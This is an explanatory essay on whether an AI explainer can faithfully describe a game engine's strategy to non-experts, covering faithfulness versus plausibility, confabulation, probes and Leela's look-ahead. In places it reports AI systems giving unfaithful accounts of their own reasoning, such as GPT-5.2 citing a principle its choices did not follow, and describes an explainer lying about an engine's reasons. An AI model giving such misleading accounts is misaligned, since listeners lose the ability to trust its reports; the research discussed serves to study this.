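# Can one AI system faithfully explain the strategy of another to non-experts?

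## The agent, the explainer and the listener

When one AI system explains another, three parties are involved: an agent that acts, an explainer that describes in ordinary words why the agent acts as it does, and a listener who has to rely on the description. The agent may be a chess or Go program, a simulated robot or a language model. A description can sound right and still be wrong about the agent, and the people who need it most are usually the least able to notice.

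A club player is reviewing a lost game in which they grabbed a pawn on move 23. The chess engine, a program that calculates good moves, prefers to slide a rook along the back rank to d1, a quiet move that captures nothing and gives no check. It shows the player only the move, a slightly higher score than the capture received, and a string of further moves. The player asks a language model why the rook move is better. The model answers that the rook takes over the open d-file before Black can, and that the pawn can wait. This is fine as general chess advice, but it may have nothing to do with the engine's preference. The engine could prefer the move because it prevents a knight fork six moves later. The player can't see which explanation is right, and has to decide whether to believe the model's answer.

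Software companies already sell AI explainers. ChessBase (2026), a publisher of chess software, advertises its new assistant as giving "not just an evaluation number, but the REASON behind it". In a test, the company opened Game 8 of the World Championship between Gukesh and Sindarov and asked what both sides' plans were. Within seconds the assistant produced a verdict on who stood better, an account of the pawn structure, and plans for White and Black. According to ChessBase's *When Chess Starts to Sing* (2026), the assistant can use the functions of the chess program around it, so it can check its verdict with an engine. Such a check can confirm which side stands better, but not whether the reasons in the text are the engine's reasons.

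In this example the engine is the *agent*, the AI system whose behaviour somebody wants explained. The language model is the *explainer*, and the club player is the *listener*. Experiments often use another language model as the listener, because recruiting people is slow and expensive.

### How the agents choose

A classical chess engine has an evaluation, which scores a position, and a search, which looks ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes both in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free engine that has long been among the strongest. The program turned each position *s* into a list of features φ(s) that people had designed, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results: v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw. This sum is misleading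 when a capture is pending, because the material is about to change, so the program played out the captures before calculating the sum.

The search assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, a rule called minimax. Say White can play A or B. After B, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +0.3 and +0.2 to White. After A, they lead to −0.4 and +0.9. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so B is worth +0.2 and A is worth −0.4. White therefore plays B, even though A could lead to the +0.9 position. If the program has already evaluated B, it can skip the other reply to A once it finds the −0.4, because that reply can't raise A's value, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning.

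Real engines repeat the whole procedure one half-move (a *ply*) deeper each time, and they add many riskier shortcuts. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each ply, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate.

The number beside a move therefore evaluates a position many moves later, at the end of the line in which both sides play their best. An explainer that talks about the pawns currently on the board may be describing a different position from the one the engine scored. Stockfish also no longer scores that later position using a list of named, handmade features, which its developers have replaced with a neural network (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*).

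AlphaZero, introduced by Silver and colleagues, never had such features. Its neural network, with parameters θ, takes a position s and returns two outputs, (**p**, v) = f_θ(s). The vector **p** gives a probability for each move, which *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens to a "first glance" at the board. The number v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many continuations. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet visited often. At the end AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second in chess, against 70 million for Stockfish, so the network's first glance replaces much of the brute calculation in a classical engine.

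The network learns from games against itself. After these games the training procedure shifts the parameters so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and **π** is the distribution over moves that the search arrived at. The first term shrinks as the forecasts of results improve, and the second as the first glance comes closer to what the search found. The third keeps the parameters small. Nothing in the formula mentions a fork, a weak square or a plan. If the network represents such things, it does so because they helped with the forecasting, and it may represent them in a form that no chess book contains. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, follows AlphaZero's design, and so does KataGo in the game of Go.

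Many agents outside board games choose an action without searching at all. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual framework. At each step the agent receives a state s (for a simulated car, say, its speed and the distance to the next obstacle), chooses an action a, and gets a reward r. The *policy* π is the rule that links states to actions, either as one fixed action per state, π(s) = a, or as probabilities, π(a|s). Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected total reward. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

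Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, α sets the size of each correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. A car trained this way brakes because braking has the highest estimate, so there is no sequence of expected events to show anyone.

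### What an engine reports

Engines report more than that, but still not much. *Source code for chess.engine*, from the python-chess programming library, lists the usual fields: a score, the search depth, the number of positions visited, the probabilities of a win, draw or loss, and the *principal variation*, the engine's predicted sequence of best moves for both sides. In a sample session in Lucidar's *How to use Stockfish in command line*, the first line of output from the starting position includes "score cp 2", "nodes 27" and "pv g1f3". This means that after visiting 27 positions, the engine rates White two hundredths of a pawn ahead, and its predicted first move is the knight from g1 to f3.

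The "cp" stands for centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.0 used to mean an advantage worth about one pawn. The Stockfish developers have since rescaled it so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw. These chances come from games that Stockfish played against itself, so they are a poor guide to a game between two club players. A non-expert could easily misread the score in this way even before an explainer adds anything to it.

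Go players have similar displays. *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* describes a program that colours the moves KataGo considered by how many points each is expected to lose, and shows a principal variation for each. The program can also show which player is likely to own each intersection, and which move the network would choose without "reading", the Go player's word for calculation.

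None of this explains why the engine prefers the rook move. The club player can see from the score how much better the move is, and from the principal variation one way the game might continue, but neither shows which threat or weakness would have to be absent for the engine to choose something else. Even the label "blunder" on a chess website comes from the website, since Stockfish supplies only evaluations and a best move. Strong players can work out some of the reasons by trying alternatives against the engine, but they have limits too. Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, said in an interview that people can still disagree with engines but have lost the ability to explain why. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) quote the remark in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* as part of their case for putting engine strategies into words.

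### Why a language model can comment without calculating well

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of writing to predict the next piece of a text, and then train further to follow instructions. The writing includes a great deal of chess commentary, with advice such as putting rooks on open files and knights on outposts. This advice fits thousands of positions, and a model can produce it without working out what happens after the opponent's reply. Calculating a sequence of moves requires more precision, because overlooking one capture can ruin the whole sequence.

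Bhaskar and colleagues measured both abilities. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, graded explanations for fluency from 1 to 5, and the general-purpose models all scored above 4.9. So did C1-4B, a small language model trained on chess, which lost all 32 of its games. However, *CHSM8* (2026), which tested C1-4B separately, points out that it was trained on chess problems, not whole games. When GPT-5.6-Sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote out a principal variation, 33% to 39% of their lines contained at least one mistake, defined as a move that lowered the expected win rate by 10% or more.

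"Without calculating well" is relative, however. The two models were rated 2071 and 2201 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. That is probably better than most club players, but far below the engines whose moves such a model might have to explain. In *Game Arena* (2026), which pitted ten leading models of early 2026 against each other, the weaker ones attempted more and more illegal moves as a game went on. One plausible cause is that late positions are nearly always new, so the models have less writing about them to draw on.

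### What the explainer gets to see

How much an explainer relies on such stock phrases depends partly on what it can access. With the least access, it sees only the agent's *behaviour*, meaning which action the agent took in which state. Saulières calls such methods model-agnostic. They treat the agent as a black box, and some train a simpler imitation of it, such as a decision tree, and explain that instead. These methods work on any agent, but many reasons can lead to the same actions. In the club player's game, both the open file and the knight fork fit the rook move perfectly.

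An explainer can also receive the agent's *reported calculations*. Cui and colleagues gave language models part of Stockfish's strategy as a tree, with the engine's best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's turns. ChessBase's assistant, which can use an engine, seems to belong here too. Such a tree could reveal the knight fork, but it does not explain why the engine's network scores the final positions as it does. There is no such tree for the simulated car.

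The fullest access an explainer can have is to the agent's *internal states*. A neural network works in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. The vector of numbers at one layer for one input is called an *activation*. The Leela network that Bhaskar and colleagues use has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares by 1,024 numbers, or 65,536 numbers per layer for a single position. Whatever the network computes about a position must be somewhere in these numbers, but nobody can read it from them directly.

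The basic tool for reading an agent's activations is the *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept from them. To build one, researchers collect positions and label each by whether, say, a knight fork is possible. They run the positions through the agent, store the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier on some of the positions. If it classifies the remaining positions correctly, the information is present at that layer. That alone does not show that the agent uses the information to pick a move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used a similar method to look for human chess concepts at each layer of AlphaZero, counting the input as layer zero.

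An explainer can take in an agent's activations without a person in between. Bhaskar and colleagues' model, QUEEN, adds connections between Leela's network and a language model so the language model can use Leela's activations while it writes. But QUEEN chooses its own moves, which often differ from the ones Leela would choose, so it is not simply an explainer of Leela.

### The question, and why games suit it

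The first question is whether an explainer with one of these kinds of access to an agent can explain its decisions faithfully to a listener who cannot judge them alone. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the agent actually reaches its decisions, to a stated degree and at a stated level of detail. The second question is whether anyone can establish that an explanation is faithful without relying on how convincing the listener finds it.

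Games suit this question because much of what an explainer writes about them can be checked. A program can list every legal move in a position (20 at the start of a chess game, typically about 35 later) and so catch commentary that relies on an illegal one. Researchers can set up any position, remove a piece and see whether the agent still makes the same choice. They can also measure the quality of moves with a game engine. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that engines are not formally optimal, but consider them accurate enough to treat their recommendations and evaluations as the ground truth.

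The standard used to grade listeners' decisions is often the agent itself. Cui and colleagues use Stockfish 16 both to build the strategy that the language model describes and to grade the moves of people who read the description. In chess this probably does little harm, because the engine is much stronger than any person or language model in the experiment. For an agent trained to do a less studied job, there may be no independent judge of its decisions.

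## Faithful, plausible and confabulated explanations

The language model's comment about the open file may convince the club player whether or not it matches the engine's reasoning. Researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, using definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how closely it matches the agent's actual reasoning. The paper is about programs that process language, but its definitions work just as well for a chess engine.

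It is easy to build an explainer that has one quality and lacks the other. Suppose a developer trains a language model on thousands of annotated games until it comments like a grandmaster. The training rewards comments that resemble human ones but does not tie them to the engine. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on human explanations as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. By contrast, a printout of every number in the engine's network would be faithful but useless to the player.

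They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation is the program's actual reasoning. A less plausible explanation might have made the judge suspicious.

For this reason they oppose testing faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, since people who could answer would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Imagine a program that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions,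 although every highlight misrepresents how the program decided. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts this kind of usefulness as a third quality, *utility*.

### Faithfulness comes in degrees

Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that every explanation method will be wrong about the model on some inputs, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is and on which inputs. A chess explainer might be reliable in endgames with few pieces and unreliable in crowded middlegames, and a player who knew this could still use it for endgames.

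They left the measurement itself to others. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), of the company Guide Labs, offer a more exact definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It relies on interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal state. Their explanations give each factor a share in the output, and these shares imply how much the output should change if somebody removes the factor. If Δ̂ is the predicted change and Δ the observed one, the explanation has to satisfy

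|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance ξ.

In that work, the output is the score a language model gives to a possible next word, but the same idea applies to chess. If an engine scores a rook move 1.0 higher than a pawn capture, the explainer might attribute 0.8 of that lead to a knight fork. If we then change the position just enough to make the fork impossible, the lead should shrink by 0.8. If it shrinks by 0.7, the explanation is off by 0.1, which is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.2 but not with one of 0.05.

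Madsen and colleagues add that the interventions must resemble the model's training data. An engine's evaluation of a board with no king would reveal little about how it evaluates normal positions. The labels must also accurately describe the internal variables. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The predicted changes can then be exactly right while the label misleads readers, and non-experts will usually read only the label. However, Madsen and colleagues trained their own language model to meet this definition by making it pass much of its computation through labelled concepts, which Stockfish and Leela don't have.

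### Same moves, different processes

An explanation is faithful to an agent's *behaviour* if it lets a listener predict what the agent does, and faithful to its *process* if it identifies what produces that behaviour. The game of Nim shows the difference clearly because mathematicians worked out its winning strategy more than a century ago.

Two players take turns removing counters from piles. On each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Say the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 counters. To find the winning move, write each number in binary and count the 1s in each column:

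| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column has an odd count. Taking two counters from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, or 001, 100 and 101 in binary, which gives every column an even count. A board like this is called balanced. Any move unbalances a balanced board, because it changes exactly one pile and therefore at least one column. An unbalanced board always has a move that balances it. The empty board is balanced, so a player who balances the columns on every turn will eventually take the last counter.

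Three programs now play from these piles. The calculator counts the columns. The searcher plays out every continuation, without using binary, until it finds a move after which the opponent can't win. The table player looks up a stored move for each position, which is practical because these piles allow only 120 positions. All three take two counters from the pile of 3.

"It balances the columns" is faithful to the behaviour of all three programs, but it describes the process of only the calculator. In 102 of the 120 positions the columns are unbalanced, and a listener who knows the rule can predict that any of the programs will leave a balanced board. In the other 18 the board is already balanced, so the rule gives no guidance.

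An explanation can also be faithful without helping a listener predict the system's next move. For example, "It looks its move up in a table" is a true account of how the table player chooses its moves, but it doesn't tell a listener what is in the table.

The right description of a process also depends on the level of detail. If a programmer filled the table by counting columns, balance explains why the table contains those moves, even though the program counts nothing during a game. Both statements are true, and a listener needs to know which one the explainer is making.

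Many tests of faithfulness don't account for this. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in their field relied on unstated assumptions. One of these, which they call the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. They stated the assumption without defending it, and the three Nim programs are a counterexample to it. A method that correctly reported that one program counts, one searches and one looks up its moves would fail the test, while a method that reported column-counting for all three would pass.

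### Which level a listener needs

The column rule is true of Nim, so someone learning the game can use it whichever program it came from, and even if no program uses it. A club player can likewise learn something from a comment about open files that has nothing to do with the engine's reasons. But they may learn the wrong lesson about this position, and take the pawn the next time a knight fork is coming.

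Predicting where an agent will fail usually requires knowing its process. The games with piles of 3, 4 and 5 counters didn't show how the three players would handle more piles. If somebody adds a fourth pile, the table player has no entry for the new position. If they add twenty piles, the searcher runs out of time, while the calculator hardly slows down.

Blame can depend on process alone. In a tournament that forbids outside help, a person who looks up moves on a hidden phone is cheating, even if someone playing fairly, by counting columns in their head, would produce an identical game record. Similarly, it matters to the judge whether the program's prediction rests on the defendant's past offences or on their address, even if both lead to the same number.

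### Is it enough to predict the agent?

There is a good case for judging faithfulness by behaviour alone. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs, which they see as the main benefit of explanations to users. If the searcher and the calculator always made the same move, knowing that they differ inside would be of little use to a listener. A behavioural standard also works for models whose internal states are secret.

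This standard can expose false explanations. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. This showed, without any need to look inside the model, that the principle did not govern its choices.

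The objection is that nobody can try every input, and two processes can agree on every case tried so far and differ on the next. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a critique of tools that turn a network's activations into English. One of their examples is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts seemed to confirm the ability, and the claim that Hans could do arithmetic predicted his behaviour very well until Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who did not know the answers. Hans then failed, because he had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture.

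The same thing can happen in Nim. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a board with one pile of 2 and many single counters, say 100. The winning first move is to take the whole pile of 2, which leaves an even number of single counters. Every later turn removes exactly one counter, so an agent that has memorised this first move cannot lose, and "it leaves an even number of piles" predicts all of its games. If the board has 57 single counters instead, the winning move is to take one counter from the pile of 2, leaving 58 single counters. The agent takes both and loses. Zhou and Riis call an agent a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in any legal position.

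Zhou and Riis also trained agents in the style of AlphaZero on larger boards. With five piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the agent's network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time. With six piles, it managed just over 60%, and with seven, close to 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the seven-pile agent kept getting better at beating earlier versions of itself for roughly the first 420 rounds of training. Someone who watched it improve could easily have concluded that it was learning the rule. The results show that an agent can get better at winning without learning to evaluate positions. They don't show one agent breaking down as its board grows, because each board had its own agent.

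*NIM*, a web demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, adds another process that can produce winning moves. A network given both the previous and current positions can learn to restore what the opponent has just changed. This should work well if the game was balanced before the opponent moved, but it would not help in a position set up from scratch, where there is no previous move to respond to.

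Faithfulness matters more when the next case differs more from the tested ones. A club player who reviews ordinary games may never need more than good predictions about similar positions. But when an agent enters new conditions, or an opponent can choose the position, past behaviour is a poor guide to where the agent will go wrong. A listener who knows the agent's process at least knows where to look for likely errors.

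### What confabulation is

An explainer can produce an explanation without knowing the process it is explaining, which psychologists call confabulation when people do it. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article about confabulation in everyday life, uses Coltheart and Turner's definition, in which a person confabulates if they don't know or can't access the answer to a question but answer anyway, without admitting this and without intending to deceive. For an AI explainer, it is simpler to leave out intentions and define a confabulation as a fluent account of reasons that does not derive from the process it is supposed to describe.

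The rook move shows how confabulation differs from factual error, simplification and lying. Suppose the engine prefers the move because it prevents a knight fork. A language model that sees only the move, and writes that the rook takes over the open file, is confabulating. If the model receives the engine's calculations but names the wrong square for the fork, it has made a factual error. If it writes "this stops a knight fork" and leaves out the hundreds of other lines the engine examined, that is an honest simplification, since a reader who believes it won't expect anything false. Finally, the model would be lying if it received the calculations showing the fork but wrote about the open file anyway, to make the reader believe something it represents as untrue.

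The comment about the open file is identical in the lie and in the confabulation, so even careful reading can't tell them apart. The confabulated comment could even be correct, if the file happened to influence the engine's play, but it would still be a confabulation because the model had no information about what influenced that play. It helps to find out what information the explainer had and whether different information would have changed what it wrote.

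### The evidence from people

Vivid evidence of confabulation comes from people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The left half also produces speech, but it had not seen the snow, and the patient explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

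*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* recounts how researchers later extended this line of work to people with intact brains. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewers asked about it directly.

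In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named products. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

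Nisbett and Wilson thought that people get such reasons from general ideas about what usually causes what. A third study supports this. In it, 152 people read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some got a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups presumably made the same mistake because they shared the same theory about sad stories. A language model trained on a lot of chess commentary has similarly learned general ideas about rooks.

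These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The cue may also have been only one of several causes, so a student who said "my mother uses Tide" could have been naming a real and perhaps more important one. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the evidence compares individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any particular person was unable to observe. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

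Choice-blindness experiments largely avoid the problem with groups, because the experimenters know what each person chose. Šekrst and Geld describe the original 2005 design by Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The team later compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices and found few systematic differences, which suggests that confabulations may be hard to recognise by their style.

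People do sometimes know their own reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each with nine attributes such as size or quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights calculated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes, and 0.57 with films. When the researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of only 0.44 on average. However, the task made introspection easier because it listed the attributes and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people might do better under such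 conditions.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether participants were just inferring their reasons from their own choices. They showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' estimates correlated with the actual weights at roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which is well above zero but clearly lower than the correlations for the participants' own estimates. An explainer that sees only another system's moves must likewise infer the system's reasons from its choices.

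## What "the strategy" of a game engine is, and whether human concepts describe it

To judge whether an explanation of a strategy is faithful, we need to know what the strategy is. For a game engine, "strategy" can mean at least four things, and a chess puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows how they differ. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture opens a line to Black's king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

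A strategy can be the agent's *policy*, its choice in every possible position. The knight move is then one entry in a list far too long for anyone to read. It can be a *plan*, here the three moves that end in mate, which an engine would output as its principal variation. A chess teacher would more likely give a *reason* in human terms, for example that an unsafe king matters more than a knight. In Go the reason might be *sente*, meaning that the opponent has to answer the move immediately, so the player keeps the initiative. A strategy can also be the *computation*, the arithmetic that produces this move from this position.

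The sentence "White gives up the knight so that the rook can mate on h4" accurately describes the plan and gives a good reason for the move. But a network might play the move only because it has learned that knight jumps next to a hemmed-in king tend to work, without computing anything about the rook. The sentence would then misdescribe the network's computation. It would also be a poor guide to the network's policy, because the network would make the same jump in a position where Black could capture the rook on h4.

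### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela is like this imaginary network. They studied its policy network without the tree search it normally runs with. Even without search, the policy network reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

The network keeps a separate vector for each square, so the researchers could change one square at a time, using a technique called activation patching. They first made a small change to the board that spoils the winning move, in this puzzle on h6, which the rook's check has to cross. They ran the network on both boards, and during the run on the original board they replaced one square's vector at one layer with the matching vector from the altered board. If the network then gives the winning move a lower probability, the replaced vector held information that the network needed.

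They did this for about 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, the square where White's *second* move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its vector had an average effect large enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares other than h4, g6 and h6 or their equivalents, even the most sensitive one in each puzzle had an average effect that would cut 50% only to about 37%.

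They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of White's second move to that of the first, in this case from h4 to g6. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. A probe could read the landing square of White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

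So in puzzles like this one, "the rook can mate on h4" is a good reason for the knight move, and something that corresponds to it inside the network also helps to produce that move. But the researchers chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, because look-ahead was most likely to appear in them. In 83% of these puzzles, Black captures on the square White has just moved to, and the results were weaker in the rest.

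A follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh half-move, though they were faint at that distance, and signs that the network considers more than one line. The component in layer 12 mattered a lot when Black captures the piece that has just moved and White continues elsewhere, but much less in other kinds of puzzle. Leela therefore seems to look ahead through several mechanisms, and nobody has shown that it does so in quiet positions.

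### A solution that the network finds and then drops

Even when look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if its computation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked a different move first.

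In one of these puzzles, a mate in two, Leela gave the winning move a probability of 5.8% and chose a different move. When the researchers cut the connection in layer 12, that probability fell to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still supporting the winning move. Someone who saw only Leela's choice would say it had overlooked the mate, which fairly describes the policy but misdescribes the computation that produced it.

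In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one, and its later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations at layer 13 to give the opponent's threats less weight. This recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions, and they conclude that learned caution had overridden those solutions. I would draw a slightly weaker conclusion, because with the same shift the network also solved about a third of another set of puzzles, none of which any layer had solved before.

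It may work partly by making the network more likely to play risky moves in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them depend on a sacrifice.

With enough search, the full engine does find these winning moves, so an explainer that describes "Leela's policy" has to specify whether the term refers to the network alone or the network with search.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

People explain chess moves using concepts such as king safety, but AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a search for such concepts in AlphaZero's network. The researchers, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, defined a concept as anything a short program can calculate from a position. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, an old version that still had handmade features, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player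 still has both bishops.

For each concept c they fitted a linear probe at every layer d:

g(z_d) = wᵀz_d + b

Here z_d is the activation at that layer, and fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b so that g comes as close as possible to c. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the result into a probability. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. These did much worse for many concepts, so the probes' success on the trained network reflected something the network had learned.

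Repeating this throughout training showed when each concept appeared. Many were hard to read until about step 32,000 of a million, and then accuracy rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy usually levelled off by about layer 10 of 20.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of the game's result from a few concepts. Material and space helped from step 2,000 of training, but king safety, mobility and threats became important only from about step 32,000. Kramnik, who had not seen these findings, compared games between versions from different stages. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat its predecessor because it had a solid grasp of material, and that the main advance by step 64,000 was in king safety.

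This is good evidence that human concepts describe some of what AlphaZero has learned. But probes can't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves. The probes also revealed little about what the later layers add, and those layers are closest to the decision. Bhaskar and colleagues note that some commentary systems already have a language model write about concepts extracted from an engine. Readers of that commentary will naturally take the concepts to be the engine's reasons.

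Shared concepts don't determine which moves an engine prefers, either. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening. Two runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move, while the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Many experts consider these moves equally good. An explainer could write a convincing paragraph about why "AlphaZero" prefers the knight move, but it would be wrong for two of the four runs.

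### Go terms, and what they predict

Go has many concepts that are hard to write as a program, so Tomlin, He and Klein (*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, 2022) instead used 458,182 comments that volunteer reviewers had written on 9,524 full-size games. They trained probes on two networks, one that had learned to imitate human players and one, ELF OpenGo, that had learned by playing itself. Each probe predicted from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular term.

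Each probe's score is how often it ranks a position whose comment used the term above one whose comment didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. *Pincer*, an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scored 0.91 for both networks. *Ko*, a repeating capture, scored 0.80 and 0.86, and *atari*, a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 and 0.73. Go terms were generally easier to predict than ordinary words, but the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89.

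The modest score for atari probably reflects the reviewers' habits more than the networks' knowledge. Reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see, and they sometimes discuss one that never happened in the game. The probe is therefore predicting what a person would choose to talk about, which is useful for writing commentary that sounds human but is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

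In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested whether LoGos, a language model that plays Go, can tell when the term "atari" fits the board. They trained it further on Go terms and commentary, then tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions they had built. The positions in each pair differ in the location of one stone, so that the same move is atari in the first but not in the second. LoGos classified the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and called it atari in both in 58.1%.

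The false label was also associated with a preference for the move. In the second position, KataGo gave the move an average winning chance of 4.6%, against 48.6% for a better alternative. When LoGos called the move atari and clearly preferred one of the two, it chose the worse move 90.8% of the time. It showed a clear preference in only about one case in nine, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label caused it. If it did, "it likes this move because it is atari" would correctly explain the model's preference, even though the move is not atari.

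### A concept that is present but doesn't guide play

The reverse can happen too. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Beginners learn the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. They also learn about *dead cells*, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them.

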